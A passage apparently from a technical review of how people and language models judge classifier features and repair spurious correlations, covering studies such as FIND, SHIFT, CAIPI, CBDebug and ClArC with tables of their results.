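Every participant marks the words that the classifier should not use. The experimenter then retrains the classifier separately for each person and tests it on both newsgroup messages and the religion web pages, so comparing the two requires no extra participants. Nobody should see a score until the end. For comparison, a computer should also delete the same number of words at random from each list.

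The third group is necessary because LIME both chooses which words people look at and shows how the classifier uses them. If all three groups improve equally on the web pages, and more than random deletion does, people's prior knowledge is enough. If the third group improves less than the other two, LIME is useful for finding the words. If only the first group improves, people need to see how the classifier uses each word.

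The experiment would not have to be very large. Changes in test F1 had a standard deviation of 0.019 among the practitioners Wu and colleagues studied. With that much variation, about 60 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.01 between two groups. Results on web pages may vary more, but the difference between groups would probably be larger too, given how much hand cleaning raised accuracy there.

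The second group might well match the first, because "Posting" looks out of place in any list of words about religion. That result would not show that explanations are never needed, so the experimenter should repeat the test with a fault like the asthma pattern, where the feature belongs in the model but has the wrong effect. People who see only the feature's name would have no reason to object to it.

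## What people should be asked to judge: words, image regions, concepts or learned features

Words are unusually easy to judge. When a crowd worker deletes "Posting", the word on the screen is the feature the classifier uses, and anyone who reads English has some idea of what it means. An image classifier's features are pixels, and nobody can say whether a single pixel matters for recognising a fox. A heatmap groups the important pixels into a region a person can recognise, such as the fox's ears, but it doesn't show whether the classifier is using the ears' length, colour or outline.

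People who fail to debug a model with explanations may lack the necessary knowledge, or they may have it but be judging the wrong unit. Better-trained judges would help only in the first case.

### When heatmaps help people predict a classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, reasoned that anyone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its answers, including the wrong ones. They recruited 1,150 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the results of 723 who passed their checks. In each of three rounds, workers saw five pictures with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures. Some workers saw heatmaps from one of six attribution methods with the first five pictures, and others saw none. A control group saw heatmaps computed without the classifier, which marked whatever stood out in the picture.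 Nobody saw a heatmap while predicting.

Each worker had one of three tasks. The first used a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the background. The second used leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. The third used red foxes and kit foxes, which a standard image network often confused. In both animal tasks, the classifier was wrong about half the pictures, so workers who simply named the animal would have been bad at predicting the classifier's answers.

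| Correct predictions, average of three sessions | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No heatmap | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Heatmap of whatever stands out | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Saliency (plain gradient) | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |

Heatmaps helped a lot with wolves and huskies and somewhat with leaves, but no method clearly helped with foxes. The control group is useful because Clark and colleagues found that heatmaps often mark whatever stands out. Heatmaps of that kind didn't help with wolves and huskies, but Grad-CAM did, so people must have learned something about the classifier from Grad-CAM.

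Colin and colleagues investigated why heatmaps fail. One possible factor was faithfulness, measured by how far the classifier's score falls when the most important pixels disappear. More faithful methods were not more useful, and if anything were less so. The simplicity of a heatmap was only weakly linked to its usefulness. The best predictor of usefulness was how similar the marked regions of the two classes look to a person. Snow looks nothing like grass, so marking the snow almost reveals the rule, but one fox's ears look much like another's, so people who see them marked still don't know what to look for.

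This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three tasks that differ in other ways. The researchers picked the two foxes because the network often confused them, and its answers may not have followed a rule that people could learn from 15 pictures. A better test would use the same foxes and tell some people which property of the ears mattered.

Thomas Fel, one of the researchers, considers two remedies in his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024). The first is to train networks to rely on the parts of a picture that people rely on, which also makes the networks more accurate. The second is to replace regions with concepts, which are recurring patterns inside the network, such as a texture or a body part. A method called CRAFT extracts these patterns automatically and estimates how much each one matters. A person can then judge a pattern across many pictures instead of a region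 in one. The graduate students in the removal-and-retraining study judged patterns of this kind when they marked concepts as spurious.

### FIND: judging a learned feature from its word cloud

Neural networks for text have a similar problem, because they don't give each word a fixed weight. They turn the text into a list of numbers, the learned features, and the last layer of the network calculates

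p = softmax(Wf + b)

where f is the list of learned features, W holds their weights for each class, b is a constant for each class, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. To judge a learned feature, a person first has to know what kind of text it responds to. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, let crowd workers do this in five steps:

1. Trace each learned feature back to the words. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides a feature's value among the inputs from the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats this down to the words. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a value of 4, they receive relevance scores of 3 and 1.
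2. Collect the phrases with the highest scores across the training texts and draw them as a word cloud. One cloud contained phrases such as "love my" and "loves his", with larger type for those that activated the feature more.
3. Ask ten crowd workers which class the cloud suggests, or whether it could be either.
4. Compare the majority's answer with W. If the network uses the feature as evidence for a different class, or if the workers see no clear class, set the feature's weights to zero. This removes its contribution to the score, as deleting a word does in a linear classifier.
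5. Retrain the last layer on the original training data, leaving the rest of the network alone.

The networks in these experiments had only 30 learned features, each responding to phrases of two, three or four words, so 30 word clouds covered everything the last layer used. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues argue that this avoids the local decisions that Wu and colleagues warned about. They are partly right, because each judgement covered many texts and the workers never saw a score that might have led them to favour changes that improved it by chance. But the workers still judged one feature at a time.

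The first experiment tested whether people could tell good features from bad ones. The researchers trained networks on 500 restaurant reviews, labelled positive or negative, and on 100 product reviews from four categories. They ranked the features by how well the workers' answers about each one matched how the network used it, then disabled ten at a time. The table shows the average F1 across the classes for three networks per task.

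| Features disabled | Restaurant reviews | Product reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| Ten ranked highest | 0.676 | 0.744 |
| Ten in the middle | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| Ten ranked lowest | 0.743 | 0.821 |

The last three rows have the same number of disabled features, so the differences between them come from which features the workers preferred. The word-deletion experiments had no comparison like this. The comparison is good evidence that untrained people can judge a learned feature when the word cloud describes it well. It is much weaker evidence that they can improve the model, since disabling the lowest-ranked features raised the score by only 0.011 in one task and lowered it by 0.008 in the other.

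The researchers repeated the test with recurrent networks, which process a text word by word. On restaurant reviews, F1 was 0.799 with every feature, 0.798 without the ten ranked highest and 0.793 without the ten ranked lowest, so the ranking did not show which features mattered. They suspect that their word clouds did not describe these features accurately. If so, the poor ranking was due to the explanations rather than the workers. The recurrent networks also had many redundant features. Disabling 20 of the 30 lowered F1 by at most 0.036, so even a good ranking might have made little difference.

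### Faults that crowd workers could and could not repair

In the second experiment, the workers tried to reduce gender bias in two classifiers, one that sorted biographies into surgeons and nurses and one that detected abusive messages. To measure bias, the researchers calculated the false positive rate separately for texts that mention men and texts that mention women, then added up how far each rate was from the overall rate. They did the same for false negatives. A sum of zero means that the error rate is the same for both groups of texts.

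| | False-positive gap | False-negative gap | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Biographies** | | | |
| Original | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| Crowd workers' choices | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| One annotator with a strict rule | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| **Abusive messages** | | | |
| Original | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| Crowd workers' choices | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
| One annotator with a strict rule | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

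With the biographies, disabling about 11 of the 30 features based on the workers' answers cut the false-negative gap by more than half. With the abusive messages, disabling 12 features made the bias worse. The researchers found that many learned features combined gender with the subject of the task, such as one that responded to "his surgical expertise". A worker who is asked which class this phrase suggests can reasonably answer "surgeon", so the feature stays. Similarly, "these girls are terrible" is both abusive and about women.

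The researchers therefore asked one annotator to disable every feature whose prominent phrases included a gendered word, whatever else they contained. This reduced both gaps in both tasks, although it disabled 18 features of the abuse classifier and lowered its F1 by 0.040. Applying the rule takes no training in machine learning, and a program with a list of gendered words could probably do it. The crowd workers therefore failed more because of the mixed features and the question they were asked than because they lacked expertise.

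The third experiment tested networks on data from other sources. Its first part comes closest to repeating the word-deletion experiment, because it used the same newsgroups and religion web pages. The researchers had already removed the headers and footers from the messages, but the networks still relied on people's names, such as Keith and Schneider. In the second part, the networks learned to recognise positive and negative reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery.

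| Training data | Test data | F1 before | F1 after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newsgroup messages | Newsgroup messages | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| | Religion web pages | 0.731 | 0.799 |
| Clothing reviews | Clothing reviews | 0.862 | 0.856 |
| | Music reviews | 0.695 | 0.701 |
| | Reviews of mixed products | 0.793 | 0.797 |

The newsgroup result supports the case for non-experts because crowd workers again made a classifier better on web pages and slightly worse on newsgroup messages. This time they judged learned features, and the researchers published the figures. However, neither this experiment nor the one on gender bias included a comparison in which random features were disabled.

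The gains on other products were statistically significant but tiny. The workers' answers disabled only six features, compared with about 14 for the newsgroups, because most of what these networks had learned was relevant to any review. One of the six responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appear when a parent praises a child's clothes. Disabling it does no harm when the classifier is used on music reviews, but it can't add features that recognize praise for an album.

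Gender bias was easier to repair because it shows up in familiar words like "she" and "his", and the instructions told workers not to count these words as evidence. Nobody could have given workers a similar list for the difference between clothing and music. They would have had to guess which sensible phrases would stop being useful, and much of the loss probably came from phrases the networks had never learned.

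### SHIFT: splitting mixed features before judging them

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues acknowledge that a feature is hard to disable when some of its patterns are useful and others harmful. They also note that BERT, a widely used language model, has 768 features before its last layer, so people would have many word clouds to read. A sparse autoencoder addresses the first problem by splitting a network's activity into more specific features.

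Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a small language model. At each point in a text, a part of the network produces a list of numbers, x. The autoencoder approximates this list as

x ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b

where each v is a fixed direction that stands for one learned feature, each f is the strength of that feature in the current text, and b is a constant. There were 64 times as many features as numbers in x. Training penalises both the error of the approximation and the total strength of the features, so the autoencoder tries to describe each x with only a few.

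As an invented example, suppose the network represents a text with two numbers, where nursing is (1, 0) and femaleness is (0.6, 0.8). A text about a female nurse is then (1.6, 0.8), and the first number mixes both ideas. Setting it to zero removes all the information about nursing but only some of the information about gender. An autoencoder that has found the two directions describes the same text as one unit of each, for a total strength of 2. Using the original two numbers as features would give a total of 1.6 + 0.8 = 2.4, so the penalty on total strength favours the more meaningful description. Removing the femaleness feature leaves (1, 0), which is nursing alone.

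Marks and colleagues used these features in a debugging method called SHIFT. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. To find the features that most influenced the classifier, they estimated how much its error would change if each feature were set to zero. They found 67 such features.

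For each feature, they read the texts that activated it most and checked which words became more or less likely when they removed it. They removed one feature because it responded to female-related words in women's biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely, and kept another because it responded to "RN" and "nurse". They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to the task, set those to zero, and in one version retrained the last layer on the same biased biographies.

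The table gives the results on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% means it no longer tracked gender.

| Classifier | Profession correct | Answer matches gender | Profession correct in the worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Given only 20 keywords chosen in advance | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
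| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier's predictions matched gender more closely than profession. SHIFT nearly eliminated its reliance on gender, and after retraining it was about as accurate as a classifier trained on balanced data. The second row shows a version in which the researchers named 20 concepts, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and the classifier could use only how closely a biography matched each one. This version didn't require inspecting the original classifier and still achieved most of the improvement in overall accuracy.

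The judges were the researchers, who knew that gender was the fault because they had built the dataset. They report that removing the 55 features they chose raised accuracy as much as removing the 55 with the most effect on gender predictions, which can only be identified with labelled data that a developer may not have. But any two selections of 55 features from 67 share at least 43, so the similar result is weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems. Removing 55 features at random would have been a better comparison.

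The same researchers also tried to judge the network's individual neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. This is the clearest evidence that what people are asked to judge matters, because the judges, the network and the task were all the same. In a separate test, other people rated interpretability from 0 to 100. Neurons that influenced the biography classifier averaged 36.0, and autoencoder features averaged 81.5.

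Marks and colleagues call these raters "crowdworkers", but drew them from an online group of machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety. They say that a random sample of people would probably have varied more. The study doesn't test non-experts, though they could surely recognise a feature that responds to "she" and "her". Even the study's raters often described a feature by its topic, such as politics, and overlooked its grammar, such as plural nouns.

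### Labels that fit many features

Large networks can have millions of these features, and developers often give each a short label so that people don't have to read the texts that activate it. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 features labelled by hand in Marks and colleagues' project. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" alone covered 101 features. McCann calculated that someone who knows only the label is about as unsure which feature it refers to as if they were choosing among seven.

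Many of these features came from tests of grammar, so the repetition may be worse than usual. A shared label is harmless if every feature with it is irrelevant to the task, but it becomes a problem when the features differ in ways that matter. For example, "words about women" could describe one feature that responds to "she" and another that responds to mentions of maternity wards, and only the second would help to recognise a nurse. The usual test of a label is whether it predicts when a feature will respond, and this label could pass for both features. People deciding which features to remove should therefore see example texts as well as the label.

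### Language models as judges

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the human judge in SHIFT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wanted an automatic way to compare autoencoders, so they measured how much of the possible improvement a repair achieved:

(accuracy after removal − original accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with ideal training − original accuracy)

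The human judgements in the first SHIFT experiment would score (88.5 − 61.9) ÷ (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86, without retraining.

Claude saw five texts that activated a feature and the five words the feature made most likely, then rated how closely the feature was related to each concept, such as gender or profession. The researchers labelled 60 examples by hand and adjusted the instructions where Claude disagreed. Agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If chance agreement were 50%, Claude and the researchers would have agreed on 72% and 79% of features. Agreement on new examples may be lower, because the researchers seem to have measured it on the examples they used to improve the instructions. Claude also tended to miss real connections between features and concepts, which in SHIFT means removing features that the classifier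 needs.

Autoencoders that scored well with Claude's judgements also tended to score well without them (a correlation of 0.81). But the version without a judge uses gender labels to find the features to remove, so it works only when someone already suspects that gender is the problem.

In a larger comparison, *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) had three psychologists and the language model Qwen3-235B-Thinking judge 723 candidate features. The psychologists answered separately and then discussed their disagreements.

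| | Psychologists accepted | Psychologists rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model accepted | 103 | 183 |
| Language model rejected | 35 | 402 |

The two psychologists agreed on 70% of the features, but mostly because both rejected so many. Kappa, calculated from these counts, is only 0.31. Of the participants in this research, the psychologists come closest to subject experts without machine-learning training, although they were judging whether features were valid, not repairing a classifier.

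Three other papers report closer agreement, but on easier questions. In *C²R* (2026), three people with high-school-level English used descriptions of 30 features to predict when each would respond. *From Input to Output* (2026) compared an automatic score with two people's ratings of whether an interpretation was plausible. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used two language models and no human judges to rate how coherent each feature's example texts were.

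| Paper | Judges compared | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *C²R* | Three people and GPT-5-mini | 97.3% of answers; correlation of scores 0.74 |
| *From Input to Output* | Each of two people and an automatic score | 38 and 37 of 40 features |
| *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o | Rank correlation 0.74 |

A judge can predict perfectly when a feature will respond to "she" without considering whether a classifier of nurses should use that feature. Whether it should depends on the classifier's purpose, and Claude agreed with people only moderately on that kind of question. Newer language models may do better. No published study seems to have asked non-experts to mark an autoencoder's features as irrelevant and then tested the edited classifier, so FIND remains the best evidence on whether non-experts can judge learned features.

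*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* recommends combining the two kinds of judge, with a psychologist checking the language model's labels and a panel of three settling uncertain cases. This saves a lot of work, but if people review only the features the language model accepts, they will never see the 35 it wrongly rejected, and in a debugging task one of those could be the fault.

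## Whether removing a feature removes the fault

Even when a person correctly identifies a word that a classifier shouldn't use, deleting it may not improve the classifier. The misleading pattern is still in the training data, so when the developer retrains the classifier, the algorithm can learn the same pattern from the remaining features.

### When another feature takes over

"Posting" and "Host" come from the same line of a newsgroup header. As an invented example, suppose they always occur together, and training picks their weights, p and h, to make this sum as small as possible:

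(p + h − 2.1)² + 0.1(p² + h²)

The first part represents the error on the training messages, which is lowest when the two weights add up to 2.1. The second part is regularisation, which penalises the square of each weight. This penalty is smaller when the two words share the weight than when one word has it all, so the result is p = h = 1. A Christian message might contain the header line and other words whose weights add up to −1.5. A positive score means atheism, and the other weights stay the same throughout.

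| Step | Weight of "Posting" | Weight of "Host" | Score of the message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original classifier | 1 | 1 | +0.5 (wrong) |
| Delete "Posting" | none | 1 | −0.5 (right) |
| Retrain | none | 1.91 | +0.41 (wrong) |
| Delete "Host" and retrain | none | none | −1.5 (right) |

Deleting "Posting" corrects the message's classification, but retraining makes it wrong again. Someone inspecting the model a second time would probably notice that "Host" has taken its place, because the weight of "Host" has almost doubled and the word looks just as out of place. Finding such substitutes may be one reason the crowd workers' classifiers kept improving over three rounds of deleting and retraining.

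More rounds help less when many features carry the same pattern. If 40 words appeared with the header instead of two, each would get a weight of only about 0.05, and a ten-word explanation might show none of them. Even if a person found and deleted ten of them in each of three rounds, the remaining ten would have weights of about 0.21 each, and the classifier would rely on the header almost exactly as much as it did at the start.

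The kind of regularisation also affects which words the person sees. The lasso penalises the size of each weight without squaring it, so the total penalty is the same however the weight is divided between the two words. The algorithm may then put all the weight on "Posting" and none on "Host", in which case "Host" would not appear in any explanation until "Posting" was removed.

Repeated rounds of removing features will not remove the fault if the feature the model uses instead looks like a good one, or if nobody can tell what it means, as with the undescribed image features in the KDD Cup data.

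### Counterexamples and penalties

Deleting a feature takes little effort because a person marks it only once for the whole model. But it works only when the irrelevant information has its own feature. A watermark that appears in different places across images has no fixed set of pixels to delete. Two other repairs keep all the inputs and change how the model learns from them.

One is to add counterexamples, which are copies of a training example in which only the irrelevant part varies. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* by Teso and Kersting does this with a method called CAIPI:

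1. The program picks an example that would be informative to label, and shows the person its prediction with a LIME explanation.
2. If the prediction is wrong, the person corrects the label. If the prediction is right but the explanation includes something irrelevant, the person marks that part.
3. For each marked part, the program makes several copies of the example. It changes the marked part at random, or takes a value from another example of the same class, and gives every copy the same label.
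4. The program adds the copies to the training data and retrains the model.

In a linear classifier, two copies of an example that differ only in the marked feature get the same score only if that feature's weight is zero. Training on the copies doesn't force the scores to be exactly equal, but it pushes the weight toward zero.

Teso and Kersting tested the copies on 70,000 small pictures of clothing and shoes. Each picture had a patch in a random corner. The patch's shade revealed the label in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A network trained on these pictures labelled 48% of the test pictures correctly. Adding one copy of each training picture, with a random patch, raised this to 82%, and adding more copies raised it above 85%. The program had the exact location of every patch, so these results show what perfect corrections can achieve.

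Another of their tests resembles the "Posting" and "Host" example. Two different rules about coloured squares gave the same answer for every picture, so the labels could not show which rule was right. Corrections had little effect on a support vector machine that penalised squared weights, which kept using both rules. The same corrections worked much better on one that penalised weights without squaring them.

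In the CAIPI experiment on newsgroup messages, a simulated user made the corrections, which were always right and complete. The only people in the study were 17 undergraduates, who made no corrections but watched a model learn and said whether they believed it had found the right rule.

The other repair penalises the model for relying on what the person has marked. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, train the model to minimise

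−Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log pₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log pₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

- The first term penalises wrong answers. yₙₖ is 1 if k is the correct class for example n and 0 otherwise, and pₙₖ is the probability the model gives that class.
- The second term penalises wrong reasons. Aₙⱼ is 1 if the person marked input j of example n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much a small change in that input, xₙⱼ, would change the model's log-probabilities.
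- The third term is ordinary regularisation of the model's parameters, θ.

The two λs set how much the second and third terms count. For a linear classifier with two classes, the penalty for using "Posting" in one message is λ₁w²(1 − 2p)², where w is the word's weight and p is the probability of atheism. If w is 1 and p is 0.9, the penalty is 0.64λ₁. It falls to zero if the classifier stops using the word.

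This repair needs a model with usable derivatives, and it takes more work because the marks apply to individual examples. DeepFuse, the tool for drawing outlines on pictures, used a similar penalty. *XMD* (2023) applied the idea to text classifiers. Users mark words in an explanation, and the program retrains the model so that its explanations match the marks.

Neither repair stops the model from switching to a substitute feature. If the person marks only "Posting", the penalty doesn't apply to "Host". Counterexamples may even make the model rely more on "Host", because "Posting" varies in the copies while "Host" still correlates with the label. The person would have to recognise that both words belong to the same header line and mark the whole line.

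### Removing a concept from a concept bottleneck model

A concept bottleneck model first scores a picture for concepts that people can understand, such as "hooked beak" or "forest", and then uses a simple layer, usually linear, to turn the scores into a label. A person can read the list of concepts and remove any that the model shouldn't use, much as the crowd workers in FIND disabled learned features.

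*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* gives two reasons why removing concepts may not be enough to fix a model. The remaining concepts may carry some of the same information, and the model may have relied so heavily on the removed concepts that it never learned to use the right ones. Enouen and Galhotra, who wrote the paper, tested this with the six computer science graduate students who marked concepts as spurious.

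Each student worked on two kinds of model. PIP-Net used about 100 to 200 concepts, shown as patches from training pictures, while Post-hoc CBM used about 10 to 30, named in words. One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, with the background as the misleading clue. The other was to tell cats from dogs, where the misleading clue was whether the scene was indoors or outdoors. The table shows worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of class and background the model handles worst.

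| Worst-group accuracy | PIP-Net, birds | PIP-Net, cats and dogs | Post-hoc CBM, birds | Post-hoc CBM, cats and dogs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Remove the marked concepts | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Remove them and retrain normally | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Remove them and retrain with CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

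Removing features without retraining helped PIP-Net slightly but badly hurt Post-hoc CBM, which had few other concepts left to use. Ordinary retraining repaired most of that damage, but partly by replacing the removed concepts with similar ones. The five concepts that counted most towards "landbird" included "forest" and "tree" before the repair and "bamboo" afterwards.

The students probably couldn't have prevented this. The model draws on a bank of several hundred concepts but gives most of them no weight, and the interface showed only those in use. Anyone who objected to "forest" would presumably object to "bamboo" in a second round, but the bank also contains "bush", "palm" and "plant", which could replace it. "Green primary color" also entered the top five. If its score rises when the background is green, it is another substitute, and most people would keep it because it describes a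 bird.

CBDebug is the researchers' own method of retraining. It uses the removed concepts to find out which pictures follow the misleading pattern:

1. Score every training picture for the concepts the person removed.
2. Shuffle the labels in a copy of the data, which breaks any link between those concepts and the labels. Train a second classifier to tell shuffled pairs of scores and labels from real ones.
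3. Give each picture the weight u = η/(1 − η), where η is the probability that its pair came from the shuffled data.
4. Paste or blend images of the removed concepts into some of the pictures with low weights, without changing their labels, then retrain with the weights.

Of 1,000 messages in the newsgroup data, 218 about atheism and 2 about Christianity contained "Posting". Shuffling the labels would put about 110 of these messages in each class. The 2 messages about Christianity therefore each get a weight of 110/2 = 55, and the 218 about atheism each get 110/218, or about 0.5. With these weights, "Posting" is equally common in both classes, and so is "Host" if the two words always occur together. Reweighting can therefore deal with substitutes that nobody has marked, as long as they appear in nearly the same examples as the marked feature.

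Two messages now count as much as 110, which is a drawback because a model can memorise them. The altered pictures in the last step are meant to make training depend less on so few examples.

CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy in all four cases, and average accuracy also rose. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the result for Post-hoc CBM on birds had a standard deviation of 16 points. In that case, reweighting without the altered pictures reached 55.6% worst-group accuracy, slightly higher than CBDebug.

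The researchers gave the students a good deal of help. In the instructions, they described a wolf classifier that relied on snow and warned that they had put some possibly spurious concepts in the bank. Even so, pairs of students who judged the same text-based model agreed only 51% of the time on birds and 45% on cats and dogs, compared with 98% and 82% for PIP-Net's patches. The repair may have worked anyway because "lake" and "sea" pick out many of the same pictures, so marking either one leads to similar weights.

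The researchers also had a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, do the marking, and tested a classifier that told blond from dark hair but relied on gender. CBDebug raised the classifier's worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered its average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%. Whether this is an improvement depends on who will use the classifier and how much each kind of mistake matters.

### Repairs when almost nothing breaks the pattern

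Many later repairs act on a direction inside the network instead of an input or a named concept. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2022) introduced two of them in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. They first find a direction, v, that separates pictures with an unwanted artefact from pictures of the same class without it. One method, P-ClArC, then replaces the network's internal description of every picture, a, with

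a − (v·a)v + (v·z)v

where v has length 1 and z is the average description of the pictures without the artefact. Every picture ends up with the same amount of the artefact, so later layers can't use it to tell pictures apart. The other method, A-ClArC, adds the artefact to every picture instead, then retrains the later layers to ignore it.

The projection can also remove useful information. In the invented example of the nurses, the network represented nursing as (1, 0) and femaleness as (0.6, 0.8). Removing the femaleness direction shrinks the difference between a nurse and anyone else from (1, 0) to (0.64, −0.48), which is a fifth shorter. The model would therefore lose some information about nursing even if the person who chose to remove the direction was right that gender is irrelevant.

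Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared P-ClArC with four other repairs:

- Deep Feature Reweighting retrains the last layer on equal numbers of pictures from each group.
- Group DRO continues training the whole network, giving more weight to the groups with the largest errors.
- RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to the artefact's direction, which applies the idea of Ross and colleagues to learned features instead of inputs.
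- CFKD changes each picture just enough to change the network's answer. If a teacher says the picture still belongs to its original class, it joins the training data with its original label.

The researchers applied all five repairs to the same faulty networks. Each network had learned a shortcut, such as the strength of a watermark in pictures of smiling people, or the colour cast of tissue samples from different hospitals. Four of the five datasets came in two versions with different patterns of bias, so there were nine tests. In those four, any group that broke the pattern had only eight training pictures. The table gives averages over the nine tests, calculated from the published results. For the first four repairs, the researchers supplied the true group of every picture.

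| Repair | Average of the groups | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

All five repairs helped on average, but none reliably removed the fault. Even the best left the worst group far behind. CFKD was also among the repairs that sometimes made things worse. On one version of the tissue samples, it left the average at 75.4% but lowered the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%, so other groups gained at the expense of the one already worst off.

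Bender helped to develop CFKD, and the comparison favours it by using as the teacher a network trained on unbiased data, which a developer with a biased dataset wouldn't have. In practice, the teacher would be a person. The program made four altered versions of each picture, so that person would have 4,000 to judge for a dataset of 1,000. CFKD has an advantage against substitute features because it looks for whatever the network currently relies on, without anyone having to name it. A second round could expose a feature that had taken over after the first, but Delzer and Bender ran only one.

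Improving accuracy on the worst group can also greatly reduce accuracy on the others. In one test, the network had to judge the brightness of a small square but had learned to rely on the background. Group DRO raised its worst-group accuracy from 1.8% to 50.3%. Average accuracy across the four groups was 61.3%, so the two common groups averaged at most 72%, down from nearly 100%. On data with the same bias as the training set, overall accuracy would fall from about 98% to 72% or less. P-ClArC raised worst-group accuracy to only 37.3%, but without reducing accuracy on the common groups.

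### What the repair needs to know

For most of these repairs, someone must tell the developer which pictures have the watermark, as well as that it is irrelevant. Delzer and Bender tried to get this information from Lapuschkin and colleagues' method of grouping similar heatmaps. It worked almost perfectly for the coloured squares. For one set of face pictures, it picked out 30 as non-smiling people with a strong watermark, but only 20% of them had one. For hair colour, it grouped the pictures by background instead of gender, and the researchers couldn't get usable labels.

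Poor labels can make a repaired model less accurate than the original. On pictures of ovarian follicles, where the shortcut was the follicle's size, RR-ClArC raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% with true labels but lowered it to 68.8% with labels from the heatmaps. The researchers often needed many attempts with different settings to find the groups, and they doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have found the same ones.

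The developer must then choose among many repaired versions of the model, and the development set may be too small for this. In most of the tests, each rare group had only two pictures. A model that classifies half of such pictures correctly has a one in four chance of getting both right and looking perfect. With dozens of settings to try, the developer can easily overfit the development set. For the follicles, using the heatmap labels to choose a version of RR-ClArC was little better than picking one at random.

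### Editing a model with one cleaned picture

A more recent repair needs far fewer examples. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, start with two versions of a picture, one with the misleading pattern and one without. They then change a single layer of the network so that it responds to both in the same way. The change to the layer's weights, W, has the form

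W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

where k is what the layer receives from the picture with the pattern. C records which of the layer's inputs tend to occur together, which helps to limit the effect on other pictures, and Λ is the adjustment that makes the two responses match. A feature attribution chooses the layer. It estimates how much of the difference between the two predictions an edit to each layer could remove, and the program edits the layer with the highest score. The program can repeat this, and stops if overall accuracy falls too far.

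Yang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, after adding a pattern to some of the photographs in one class. The table shows accuracy on that class with and without the pattern. A model that ignored the pattern would be equally accurate on both.

| | Cleaned pictures used | Accuracy without the pattern | Accuracy with the pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
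| Original | | 94.4% | 100% |
| Ordinary retraining | 20 | 89.0% | 99.6% |
| P-ClArC | 20 | 16.9% | 17.1% |
| A-ClArC | 20 | 76.8% | 79.3% |
| Layer editing | 1 | 94.3% | 96.2% |
| Layer editing | 20 | 94.3% | 94.4% |

P-ClArC almost closed the gap, but only by getting about five in six pictures wrong, so a small gap alone is not evidence of a good repair. P-ClArC had improved the average in all of Delzer and Bender's tests, so its success seems to depend heavily on the setup.

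The test for layer editing is also incomplete, because it doesn't show what happens when the pattern appears on pictures of other classes, where it would do the most harm. A separate experiment comes closer to testing this. The researchers planted a trigger that made a network give a chosen label to almost any picture containing it. Editing the network with one cleaned picture cut the trigger's success rate from 99.9% to 1.3% and hardly changed overall accuracy. An edit can also weaken close variants of the fault that nobody marked. In another network, which had learned triggers in several positions, an edit made with a trigger in one corner cut the success rate for the other positions tested from nearly 100% to below 10%.

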